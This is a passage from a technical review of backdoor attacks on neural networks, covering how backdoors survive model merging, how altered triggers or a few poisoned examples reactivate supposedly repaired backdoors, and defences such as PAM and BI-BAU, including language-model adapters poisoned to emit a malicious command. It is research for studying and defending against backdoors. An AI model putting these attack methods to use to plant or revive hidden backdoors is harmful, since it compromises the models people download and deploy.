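An average gives every model the same weight, but a model that has moved further from the base contributes a larger change. Arora and colleagues tested this by varying the length of training. When they trained the backdoored model for nine passes through the data and the clean one for three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after merging, much more often than with other combinations. When they merged all six models, differences in training length had little effect.

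Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate the part of the change that carries the backdoor. They train a clean and a backdoored model on the same task and subtract one set of weights from the other:

v = W_backdoored − W_clean

Adding λv to the clean model raised attack success sharply as λ increased, but hardly changed clean accuracy. An attacker could therefore increase the backdoor's share of the weights without an obvious loss of accuracy. A defender can measure how far each model has moved from the base, but longer training may also cause a large change.

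### Backdoors that survive merging

Zhang and colleagues merged six versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned for a different task, with a backdoor in only one. Ordinary backdoors that had succeeded about 90–100% of the time succeeded at most 28% of the time after merging, and BadNets at most 5%. BadMerging, the attack they designed for this setting, still succeeded 97–100% of the time, and 92.5% of the time with eight models. The merged model's accuracy on clean images was almost the same as without the attack.

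BadMerging breaks the second premise. The attacker picks a trigger that already pushes the clean base model towards the target class, then trains the backdoor to work at many different merging weights. Every model fine-tuned from that base is likely to share some of its weakness to the trigger. In the linear example, a trigger that adds 6 in model A and 5 in model B gives the average a margin of +1.5, although B alone is not compromised in the usual sense. Without a planted backdoor, the trigger succeeded in the merged models 11% to 52% of the time, so the shared weakness explains only part of the attack's success.

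A similar weakness may explain a result that seems to contradict the dilution argument. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also merged six CLIP models for six tasks, two of them with TrojViT backdoors. After plain averaging, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time on the two affected tasks, but the triggers had already succeeded 42% and 24% of the time on clean models for these tasks. The first premise also failed, since each task had only one model trained for it, and average accuracy over the six tasks fell from 89% to 71%.

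Merging can also spread a backdoor. On a digit-recognition task whose own model was clean, merging raised the share of triggered images given the attacker's label from 36% to 73%. A defender who merges a suspect model with unfamiliar ones may therefore introduce another backdoor.

Yang and colleagues propose Defense-Aware Merging, which searches for image changes that imitate an unknown trigger, finds the weights most sensitive to them and resets those weights to their base-model values. Attacks still succeeded 64% of the time on the two affected tasks, and accuracy averaged 85% over all six tasks. An older method that weights parameters by their estimated importance lowered attack success slightly further, to 60%, but its average accuracy was only 76%. Adding BadMerging to the test raised average attack success over all tasks by at most about one point, from an already high 36%.

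Pawlak and colleagues propose a simpler defence, in which the defender plants a known backdoor, such as a white square, in a model of their own, calculates that backdoor's vector v and subtracts it from the merged model. This can weaken an unknown backdoor if the two change the weights in similar ways. The researchers found such similarities among backdoors that exploit weaknesses in the base model, and report that the defence works without knowledge of the attack. They also found that an attacker can combine several backdoor vectors into one that survives merging better, even when the trigger is an ordinary fixed patch.

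Researchers have since extended these attacks to large language models. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoored model that passes its backdoor on to the merged model, including when the other models are real ones from public collections. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that seem safe individually but lose their safety training when merged. Checking each model before merging would not reveal this problem, so a defender also has to test the merged model.

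## Changed triggers that bring a repaired backdoor back

Researchers usually test a repaired model with the trigger that the attacker used in training. An attacker who finds that this trigger has stopped working can try a slightly different one. Whether the new trigger works depends on what the repair did to the backdoor.

A repair suppresses a backdoor if it stops the original trigger from working but leaves traces in the weights that make the old behaviour easier to restore than to create in a clean model. It erases the backdoor if no such traces remain, so that an attacker who knows the old trigger has no more influence over the repaired model than over one that never had the backdoor.

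A low attack success rate fits both cases. This example uses invented margins between the target class and the correct class:

| | Backdoored | Suppressed | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on a clean input | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Added by the original trigger | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| **Margin with the original trigger** | +5 | −1 | −4 |
| Added by an altered trigger | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Margin with the altered trigger** | +5 | +1 | −3.5 |

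The attack success rate measures only how often the margin is above zero. If all images behaved like this one, the original trigger would succeed 0% of the time on both repaired models, even though one of them is close to failing.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, draw the same distinction for backdoors in language-model adapters, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* makes a similar point about pruning. Both papers test this by retraining the repaired model on poisoned examples. An attacker who cannot change the weights has to change the trigger instead.

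### The backdoor existence coefficient

In their 2024 study of reactivation, Zhu and colleagues look for traces of a backdoor in the network's activations. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares the backdoored model (A), the repaired model (D) and a clean model (C) in three steps:

1. In each layer of A, find the channels whose activations change most when an image contains the trigger. This is the trigger-activated change that Zheng and colleagues introduced.
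2. Run triggered images through all three models and record the activations of those channels. Measure how similar D's activations are to A's, and how similar C's are to A's.
3. Rescale the similarity in each layer so that A scores 1 and C scores 0, then average over the layers.

The similarity measure is centred kernel alignment, which compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of images produce similar activations in both. It is 1 when the patterns match completely. Over N layers, the coefficient is

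BEC = (1/N) Σₗ [ S_D,A(l) − S_C,A(l) ] / [ S_A,A(l) − S_C,A(l) ]

where S_D,A(l) is the similarity between D and A in layer l, and the other terms follow the same pattern. S_A,A is always 1, because A matches itself. Suppose a network has two layers, in which the clean model's similarity to A is 0.4 and 0.2 and the repaired model's is 0.7 and 0.8. The layers score 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the coefficient is 0.625.

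A defender cannot calculate this coefficient because it requires both the trigger and a clean model, but researchers who planted the backdoor themselves have both. Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high in many repaired models whose attack success was close to zero. It was especially high after FST, and lower after FT-SAM, I-BAU and SAU. They suggest that FST mainly interrupts the backdoor by resetting the last layer, while the other three methods resemble adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist harmful changes to its inputs.

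The coefficient may overstate how much of a backdoor remains. A repaired model keeps the backdoored model's channels in the same order, but a separately trained clean model may use the same positions for unrelated features. The repaired model could then look more like the backdoored model simply because it was made from it. A better test of the coefficient is whether it predicts how easily an attacker can restore the backdoor.

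### Restoring the backdoor with a small change

The attack by Zhu and colleagues keeps the original trigger ξ and adds a small change Δ to it:

ξ′ = ξ + Δ

The attacker looks for a change to triggered images that makes the repaired model assign them to the target class again. The change is the same for every image and, in the main tests, alters no pixel by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with full access to the model can use its gradients to find the change. An attacker who can only query the model submits images, sees the model's scores and searches by trial and error, with up to 10,000 queries per image.

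The researchers used the CIFAR-10 models from their comparison of NAD, FT-SAM and FST, and gave the attacker 1,000 triggered images for the search. These are average success rates over seven attacks:

| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, full access | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
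| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |

With full access, the altered trigger succeeded at least 85% of the time in every combination of attack and repair except the Input-Aware attack after I-BAU, where it succeeded 21.8% of the time.

Results were much less consistent when the attacker could only query the model, and the search sometimes made the trigger less effective. After NAD, the Blended attack's original trigger succeeded 47.6% of the time and the altered one only 14.1%. A real attacker would keep the original in such a case. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a repair erased the backdoor, because a better search might have found a change that works.

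An attacker who cannot query the model many times can repair copies of the backdoored model and design the altered trigger on those. Triggers altered using copies repaired with other methods succeeded 80.6% of the time against models repaired with SAU and 70.3% against models repaired with FST. This test used a different limit on the size of the change than the tests in the table, so the results are not directly comparable.

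For most attacks, Zhu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the backdoor existence coefficient and the success of altered triggers with full access. But they compared only six repair methods, so each correlation is based on few data points. The coefficient was also much higher after FST than after FT-SAM, even though altered triggers succeeded about 96% of the time after both.

A defender can try to disrupt the search by adding random noise to every query. In one test on a model repaired with FT-SAM, the altered trigger succeeded 87.3% of the time without noise and 74.6% with the strongest noise. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% with the weakest noise to 70.1% with the strongest, so this defense would reduce the model's accuracy more than the attack's success rate.

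### Altered triggers on CLIP

Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of pictures and captions. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs to make the model classify images containing the trigger as bananas. They then repaired the model with plain fine-tuning or with CleanCLIP, which adds separate training on the pictures and on the captions. The repaired models classified ImageNet photographs without further training for that task.

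| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning: original → altered trigger | CleanCLIP: original → altered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.7% | 64.6% → 82.1% | 17.3% → 57.8% |
| Blended | 97.7% | 49.8% → 96.6% | 18.6% → 89.6% |
| SIG | 77.7% | 30.9% → 92.6% | 21.7% → 87.0% |
| TrojanVQA | 98.2% | 82.1% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 87.4% |
| **Average** | 92.6% | 56.8% → 92.1% | 26.8% → 80.5% |

The altered triggers in the table come from an attacker with full access to the repaired model. Triggers designed on a model repaired with CleanCLIP had an average success rate of 91.7% against fine-tuned models, and those designed on a fine-tuned model had an average success rate of 70.2% against models repaired with CleanCLIP. The researchers think the changes transfer so well because the two repairs are similar.

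Neither repair had fully disabled the backdoors, so the altered triggers often strengthened an attack that still partly worked. After both repairs, the altered SIG trigger worked better than the original trigger had on the unrepaired model, so altering the trigger must do more than restore the backdoor's old strength.

### The objection from ordinary adversarial examples

An attacker can make almost any image classifier fail, even one that never had a backdoor, by changing an image slightly in a carefully chosen way. The changed images are called adversarial examples. The same change can work on many images, and Zhu and colleagues add a change of this kind to the trigger. Their altered trigger might therefore succeed through this general weakness without using the old backdoor.

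To check this, they ran the same attack against clean models. The results for repaired models are averages over all attacks and repairs:

| Dataset and network | Full access: clean model | Full access: repaired model | Queries only: clean model | Queries only: repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19-BN | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
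| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the trigger raised the attack's success rate from 2.4% to 96.5% on a model repaired with FST, but the attack also succeeded 85% of the time on a clean model, so most of the rise could come from ordinary adversarial weakness. The evidence that the backdoor returns is much better on Tiny ImageNet. There, the attack succeeded almost twice as often on repaired models as on clean ones when the attacker had full access to the model, and almost three times as often when the attacker could only query it.

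When the attacker can only query the model, the CIFAR-10 results from PreAct-ResNet18 hardly support the claim that a backdoor remains. The attack's average success rate on repaired models, 59.9%, includes a repair method that tries to reconstruct the trigger and that had left four of the seven backdoors almost fully working. Without that method, the average is 57.6%, compared with 57.0% for clean models. The attack succeeded slightly less often after NAD and FST than on clean models, much less often after SAU (43.2%), and clearly more often after FT-SAM (75.1%).

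A clean model is also an imperfect comparison because repair itself might make a network more fragile, for example if the defender fine-tunes it on only a few thousand images. Some of the gap would then come from the repair, not the backdoor. Methods such as SAU train the network to resist small changes, so they may instead make it less fragile, which could hide traces of a backdoor. Putting a clean model through the same repair before attacking it would be a fairer control.

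In slides for NeurIPS 2024, Zhu and colleagues give three reasons to think the altered trigger uses the old backdoor. The altered trigger activates the network in much the same way as the original trigger, whereas a general adversarial change does not. Searching for an altered trigger is also easier and faster when the search starts from the original, and random noise disrupts the altered trigger less than it disrupts a general adversarial change.

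The second reason is the most persuasive, because starting the search from the original trigger should give no special advantage if the repair has erased the backdoor. The similar activations are weaker evidence, because the altered trigger still contains the original one, which could be enough to produce some of the same activations.

### A search that leaves clean models unaffected

Min and colleagues ran into the same problem in their 2024 study. Their query-based reactivation attack uses a copy of the repaired model that has been briefly retrained on a few poisoned examples to bring the backdoor back. The attack trains a small network to change each image so that the repaired model responds as the retrained copy would. No pixel changes by more than 16/255, or about 0.06. The first version also fooled clean models, which suggested it was finding ordinary adversarial examples.

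They therefore added a penalty for changes that affect a clean model. An attacker may not have a clean model, so the penalty uses a stand-in repaired by exact purification, which means fine-tuning on real triggered images with their correct labels. An attacker who knows the trigger can do this. The search must then find changes that restore the backdoor in the repaired model under attack while the stand-in still labels the images correctly.

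The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, using BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC. They repaired the models with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST or a method that reconstructs the trigger. The changes had these effects:

| Model | Images with the trigger | Images without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Attack success rose by 66 points on average | Attack success stayed low |
| Clean | Attack success stayed low | Attack success stayed low |

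This is stronger evidence of a remaining backdoor than the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, because here the changed triggers hardly affect the clean models. The search also used only the stand-in, not the clean models.

The low success on images without the trigger is weaker evidence than it seems. The small network generates a separate change for each image, so it could learn to detect the trigger and add an adversarial change only when the trigger is present. The penalty also makes some difference between repaired and clean models likely, since it rewards changes that fool one network but not another. A stricter test would run the same search against a clean model, using a backdoored model's responses as the ones to imitate, and check whether the search can find changes that fool only that clean model.

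The attacker also needs the repaired model's weights to retrain a copy of it, and an outsider who can only submit images does not have them. An attacker who does not know which repair the defender used could design the changes on a model repaired in another way. Min and colleagues found that such changes succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, enough to be a threat but far less than in the main test.

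They repeated the experiment with other poisoning rates and two other networks, and report that the attack still worked. They left out of these tests any repaired models in which even retraining had barely restored the backdoor, so the results show that the attack works on other vulnerable models, but not how common such models are.

### Later tests and defences

In 2025, Dunnett and colleagues tested altered triggers on GTSRB traffic signs, using five attacks and two network designs. Their attacker could query the model without limit and design a separate change for each image. They compared their own pruning method, which uses invertible masks, with FT-SAM and SAU. Each method received 100 clean images per class.

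| Repair | Lowest success of altered triggers | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible masks | 19.1% | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| FT-SAM | 43.8% | 61.1% | 94.5% |
| SAU | 0.4% | 40.3% | 70.7% |

Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not make models more resistant to reactivation. SAU did best, as it had on CIFAR-10. Its results ranged from almost complete resistance to BadNets to a 70.7% attack success rate for SSBA, both on a ResNet.

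The experiment confirms that altered triggers can defeat these repairs, but it did not include a clean model for comparison. This is a serious omission because the attack designs a separate change for each image, as many ordinary adversarial attacks do. In the GTSRB test by Zhu and colleagues, even a single change applied to every image succeeded on clean models about half the time.

Another measurement suggests that general weakness in the models played a part. Dunnett and colleagues counted how often the models correctly labelled images with altered triggers. For all three repairs, the average was only about a third of the original clean accuracy. Attacks succeeded 20 points less often against SAU than against invertible masks, but SAU's advantage in correct labels was only about two points. Models repaired with SAU often kept images out of the target class but still mislabelled them.

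More recent work tries to make the repair itself resist reactivation. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes a method called BI-BAU and tests it on vision transformers. It reports that BI-BAU resists reactivation almost as well as an idealised form of unlearning used as a benchmark, while ANP, RNP, SAU and a method that reconstructs the trigger do not.

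The repair that came closest to BI-BAU was path-aware minimisation (PAM), which Min and colleagues had tested only against retraining. PAM resisted reactivation of some conventional attacks, including BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware, with an average clean accuracy of 83.1%, compared with 84.2% for BI-BAU. Only BI-BAU resisted reactivation of attacks designed to survive repair.

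## Relearning from a few poisoned examples

Researchers use relearning tests to look for traces of a backdoor by training the repaired model again on a few poisoned examples. If most of the old backdoor is still in the weights, these examples should bring it back, while a clean model would have to learn it from scratch. This is a more direct test than altering the trigger, which leaves the repaired model's weights unchanged.

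Min and colleagues used such a test in their 2024 study, under the name "retuning attack". On CIFAR-10 it has four steps:

1. Repair a backdoored model and check that attack success is low.
2. Collect 1,000 training images. Between one and ten of them carry the original trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest are clean.
3. Train the repaired model on these images for five passes.
4. Measure attack success again.

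The clean images are there to preserve clean accuracy. The original attack used 2,500 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 5%, so the test uses at most 0.4% as many.

The researchers put two other models through the same test. One had never contained a backdoor. The other had been repaired by exact purification, which in this case meant training for 20 passes through the clean set with the real trigger stamped on a tenth of the images. This second model shows what a repair can achieve with perfect information.

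The test used five poisoned images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. Min and colleagues kept the numbers this low partly because ten BadNets images would have significantly raised attack success on the clean model too, making the comparison unreliable.

ResNet-18 models with 5% poisoning reportedly regained about 82 points of attack success after ANP and 85 after FST, on average across the settings tested. BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

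| Model | Average before relearning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
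| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 99.97% |

After FST, a single Blended image among 1,000 almost completely restored the backdoor. The same image raised attack success on the clean model to only 8.1%. Clean accuracy changed by less than two points in every case, so the owner would not have noticed the attack by monitoring it.

Some backdoors returned only weakly or not at all. On a ResNet-50, BadNets reached only 17.9% after I-BAU and LC only 18.0% after FT-SAM, though both were still above the clean model, which stayed below 5%. On a ResNet-18 with 1% poisoning, Blended reached 0.8% after ANP, below the clean model's 2.8%, so by this test ANP had erased the backdoor. But BadNets returned to 87.1% after ANP in the same setting, so a defense's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will succeed against another.

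Exact purification is a useful benchmark, but its low scores don't prove that it erases the backdoor. It trains the network to give the correct label when the trigger is present, which may make the backdoor harder to relearn even if traces of it remain. That could be why the Blended attack did slightly worse on the exactly purified model than on the clean one.

### Retracing the line to the backdoored model

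Min and colleagues wanted to find out why exact purification held up when the other repairs did not. They measured attack success along the straight line between the backdoored model (t = 0) and the repaired one (t = 1), much as Wei and colleagues had done for plain fine-tuning. Each point on the line mixes the two models' weights, with a share t from the repaired model and the rest from the backdoored one.

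Suppose that, on one triggered image, the target class's margin over the correct class changes evenly along the line. In this invented example, the margin is +4 for the backdoored model, and −2 and −16 for two repaired models.

| Position | t = 1 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.25 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow repair | −2 | −0.5 | +1 | +2.5 | +4 |
| Deep repair | −16 | −11 | −6 | −1 | +4 |

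The trigger fails on both repaired models. It works again a third of the way back after the shallow repair, but only once t is below 0.2 after the deep repair.

The real models differed in much the same way. When the backdoored model made up just over half of the mixture (t just under 0.5), most repaired models had regained more than 20% attack success, while the exactly purified model was still at 2% or less. Its attack success stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture (t below 0.2). Clean accuracy hardly changed across the mixtures, so a defender could not have used it to tell the models apart.

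Min and colleagues conclude that most repairs stop too early. The original trigger no longer works on the repaired model, but its weights are still close to those of the backdoored model, so a little training on poisoned images can restore the backdoor. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues had found for plain fine-tuning.

The researchers also interpolated linearly between the weights of the exactly purified model and those of each other repaired model, and attack success stayed low along every line. All these models therefore lie in one connected region where the trigger fails. They relearned the backdoor at very different rates, so being in that region is not enough to make a repair last.

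This analysis is limited because t is a proportion, not a distance, so two models whose backdoors return at the same t may have moved very different distances. Relearning also may not follow a straight line. A better test of the explanation is to deliberately push a model further from the backdoored weights and see whether it then resists relearning.

### Path-aware minimisation

Path-aware minimisation (PAM), the repair that Min and colleagues propose, does this. It solves

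min over W of E[ L(f(W + ρ · d/‖d‖₂; x), y) ], where d = W₀ − W

W are the weights being repaired, W₀ the backdoored weights, L the classification loss and ρ the length of a step. The images x come from the clean set and from a second set that carries a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels y. Each update has four steps:

1. Find the direction d from the current weights to the backdoored ones.
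2. Move a copy of the current weights a distance ρ in that direction.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for this copy on a batch of images.
4. Use that gradient to update the original weights W.

Once the trigger stops working at W, ordinary training has few errors left to correct. The trigger may still work in the copy, which is nearer to the backdoored model, so the copy's gradient keeps pushing W away from that model. FT-SAM also takes its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in whatever direction raises the loss most, without reference to the backdoored model.

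The results below are averages over three or four attacks, with 5% poisoning.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, before → after PAM | Attack success after PAM | After relearning | Exact purification after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% → 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.1% → 92.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8% → 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
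| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.1% → 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

The paper reports a loss of accuracy of around two points, which fits CIFAR-10, but the loss was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet. Some results were also weaker than the averages. After relearning, the SSBA attack succeeded 14% of the time both with ResNet-50 and on Tiny ImageNet.

The comparison with BTI-DBF is the best evidence for the researchers' explanation. Both methods use the same kind of reconstructed triggers, yet after relearning on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, average attack success was 92% for BTI-DBF and 4.6% for PAM. The direction of the step evidently matters too, because combining the reconstructed triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation did not help. BadNets and Blended both returned to 100% attack success after relearning, and Blended succeeded 42.5% of the time even before it.

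So does its length. For the Blended attack, these were the results at different values of ρ:

| ρ | Clean accuracy after PAM | Attack success after PAM | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

In their main CIFAR-10 tests, the researchers set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC. Since a defender does not know which attack was used, they suggest choosing ρ to keep clean accuracy above a set level, such as 92%. As with β in NAD, the defender cannot tell from clean accuracy whether the value is large enough.

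PAM also depends on the reconstructed triggers. If the reconstruction misses part of the backdoor, the images may not produce the errors PAM needs.

### A second laboratory and ten attacks

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* repeats the relearning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10. They include Narcissus, a clean-label attack that poisons only 0.05% of the data. These are averages over all ten:

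| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success after repair | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| Exact purification | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| RNP | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

PAM did much worse here than in the original tests. Narcissus's attack success rate rose from 0% after repair to 72.7% after relearning, and Refool's rose from 6.7% to 82.5%. The paper attributes this to the reconstructed triggers, because BTI-DBF works poorly when the network's features for the trigger and ordinary images overlap. This cannot be the whole explanation, since BadNets, whose trigger is a simple patch, still returned to 58.1%.

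The two laboratories also got different results for pruning. After ANP, the success rate of BadNets returned to 100% in the tests by Min and colleagues, but only to 3.6% in the second laboratory. ANP may have removed more of the network there, since it lowered the model's clean accuracy by almost four points, compared with 0.3 in the first. The second test also added far fewer clean images to the poisoned ones, about ten, or 0.02% of the training set by the paper's description. Because the set-ups differ this much, the figures are best compared within each study.

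Even exact purification, which trains on the real trigger, failed once, when Refool's attack success rate returned to 70.8%. Either some of the backdoor survived purification, or a network can learn Refool's reflection-like trigger from very few examples. Training a clean model on the same few examples could show which explanation is right, but the comparison of individual attacks does not include a clean model.

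BI-BAU came closest to exact purification. It trains the network on images altered to imitate an unknown trigger, and adds a penalty for staying near the backdoored weights:

1 / [1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀF(θ_b − θ)]

Here θ_b are the backdoored weights, θ are the current weights, and F measures how much each direction in weight space affects the network's outputs on the altered images. The penalty is 1 at θ_b and falls towards 0 as the weights move away from θ_b in the directions that most affect those outputs.

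In a smaller test with four attacks, training on altered images without the extra terms left attack success at 5.3%, but relearning raised it to 65.7%. With the full method, attack success was 1.6% after repair and 5.5% after relearning. Most of the improvement came from the penalty together with a constraint on how the method alters the images. The test did not separate the two, so it supports moving away from the backdoored weights but does not prove that the penalty alone is responsible.

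BI-BAU's results do not hold for every network. On a vision transformer, the same version of the method let BadNets return to 55.0%.

### When a clean model learns the backdoor too

Fu and Gao ran a relearning test on language models in November 2026. They studied low-rank adapters, which people share online and add to a base model. If W₀ is one of the base model's weight matrices, the adapter changes it to

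W = W₀ + βBA

where A and B are two thin matrices and β is a fixed scale. The researchers trained an adapter for a small Qwen model on 1,000 harmless instructions and 50 poisoned ones, which taught it to answer with a malicious command whenever a certain code comment appeared. They then repaired it by removing, from each matrix B, the single direction in which added phrases changed the adapter's output most. On a test with 240 prompts, attack success fell from 60.4% to 0%.

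For the relearning test, the adapter was merged into the base model, and a fresh adapter was attached and trained on five poisoned examples. The same test was run on the base model alone and on the base model with an adapter trained only on harmless instructions.

| Starting model | After one pass | After two passes | After three passes | Loss in the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired adapter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
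| Clean base model | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Harmless adapter | 0% | 41.7% | 100% | 3.02 |

After one pass over the five poisoned examples, the repaired adapter and the clean model differ as much as they can. After two passes, both reach 100%, because five examples are enough to teach the backdoor to a model that never had it. The repaired adapter's 100% after two passes is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the backdoor survived.

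Any relearning test needs enough training for a largely intact backdoor to return, but not so much that every model learns it. The right amount depends on the task. When Fu and Gao used an adapter that produces phishing messages, the clean base model already reached 25% after one pass. Researchers therefore need to run a clean model alongside the repaired one and report how fast each learns as well as its final result. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that pruned models regained high attack success from as few as 50 poisoned samples, but without a clean model for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this was relearning.

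The loss in the first pass is a useful second measure because it does not reach a ceiling as quickly. A low loss means that the model already assigns high probability to the attacker's answers. The repaired adapter's loss was less than a fifth of the clean model's.

To see what made relearning fast, the researchers removed further directions one round at a time, now from both matrices. The share of the trigger's effect that remained in the adapter fell from 58% after one round to 12% after six. Attack success after one pass of relearning fell from 100% to 0%, with the steepest drop between the second and fifth rounds. After two passes, it was 100% no matter how many rounds of removal came before. At best, removal made the adapter behave like the clean base model in this test.

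Size alone did not explain the difference. When the researchers scrambled the directions in the poisoned adapter but kept its overall size, it relearned the backdoor no faster than the clean model. This qualifies Min and colleagues' argument about distance, because how far the weights have moved matters less than whether they have moved in the directions the backdoor uses.

A model can also resist relearning when no backdoor has been removed from it. Neither the harmless adapter nor the clean base model had ever contained the backdoor, yet after two passes the adapter scored 41.7% and the base model 100%. The adapter's resistance disappeared when the researchers rotated its directions at random, again keeping its size. Its training on ordinary answers had apparently made the attacker's answer harder to learn. A repair that includes a lot of training on harmless data could give a model the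 same resistance, so the model could pass a relearning test even if the repair hadn't erased everything. As with altered triggers, a clean model that has gone through the same repair would be a fairer control.

The main results come from 12 prompts, so 41.7% is five of them. A larger test of the harmless adapter, with 50 prompts and three training runs, gave almost the same figure, 42.0%.

### Who retrains a repaired model

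The return of an old backdoor matters very little if the attacker controls the retraining, because that attacker could also plant a new one. Ten BadNets images have a significant effect on a clean image classifier, and five examples and a second pass were enough to backdoor the clean language model. Reviving the old backdoor would save such an attacker only a few examples or a few minutes. Min and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker can change a repaired model's weights, so they also developed an attack that uses altered triggers.

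However, the test does not need a realistic attacker to be useful as a measurement. A repair uses data and reduces accuracy, so a defender wants to know whether it removed the backdoor. A large gap on this test between the repaired model and a clean one is good evidence that it did not.

The objection also leaves out the model's owner. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a common sequence in which people download a model, repair it and then fine-tune it for their own task. An outsider with no control over the training may still be able to slip an image or two into their data, and the traces left by the repair help this attacker. In the CIFAR-10 test, one Blended image in 1,000 produced an attack success rate of 99.9% on the model repaired with FST, compared with 8.1% on the clean model.

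Fine-tuning may revive a backdoor even when all the new data is clean. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can conceal a backdoor so that it returns when a user fine-tunes the model normally. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a patch trigger succeeded 0.07% of the time before fine-tuning, so testing the delivered model would have revealed almost nothing, even with the correct trigger. After fine-tuning, the trigger succeeded 94.07% of the time. In five other combinations of network and trigger, the success rate after fine-tuning was between 48.5% and 93.2%.

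How well fine-pruning protected against this attack depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after pruning and fine-tuning, no matter how many neurons Shin and Park removed. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate fell almost to zero as they pruned more.

These attackers prepared their models to react to fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that a backdoor suppressed by an ordinary repair will return in the same way. Iwahana and colleagues studied a closer case, in which they weakened backdoors by pruning and found that fine-tuning on clean images often restored them.

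A defender cannot run a relearning test on a suspect model, because the test requires examples with the real trigger. The nearest substitute is to plant known backdoors in a similar model, as Wu and Wang suggested for choosing ANP's settings. The defender can then repair that model in the same way as the suspect one and measure how quickly the backdoors return, both when it is fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples and when it is fine-tuned on the clean data the owner plans to use.

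## Repairing language and vision-language models

Most of the repair methods above were designed for image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Language models write text, and vision-language models write text about pictures. An attacker may want such a model to produce a fixed phrase, an insult, or an answer to a request it should refuse, rather than a target class. Researchers can search the output for a fixed phrase, but an unsafe answer can take many forms. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* therefore counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

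Triggers vary more too. Besides a rare string, an attacker can use a writing style or a sentence structure, neither of which has a fixed position or wording. The networks are also far larger. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, has about 7 billion weights, while a ResNet-18 has 11 million. Retraining every weight takes a lot of computation, so people usually train a small addition to the model, and that addition may contain the backdoor.

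### Low-rank adapters

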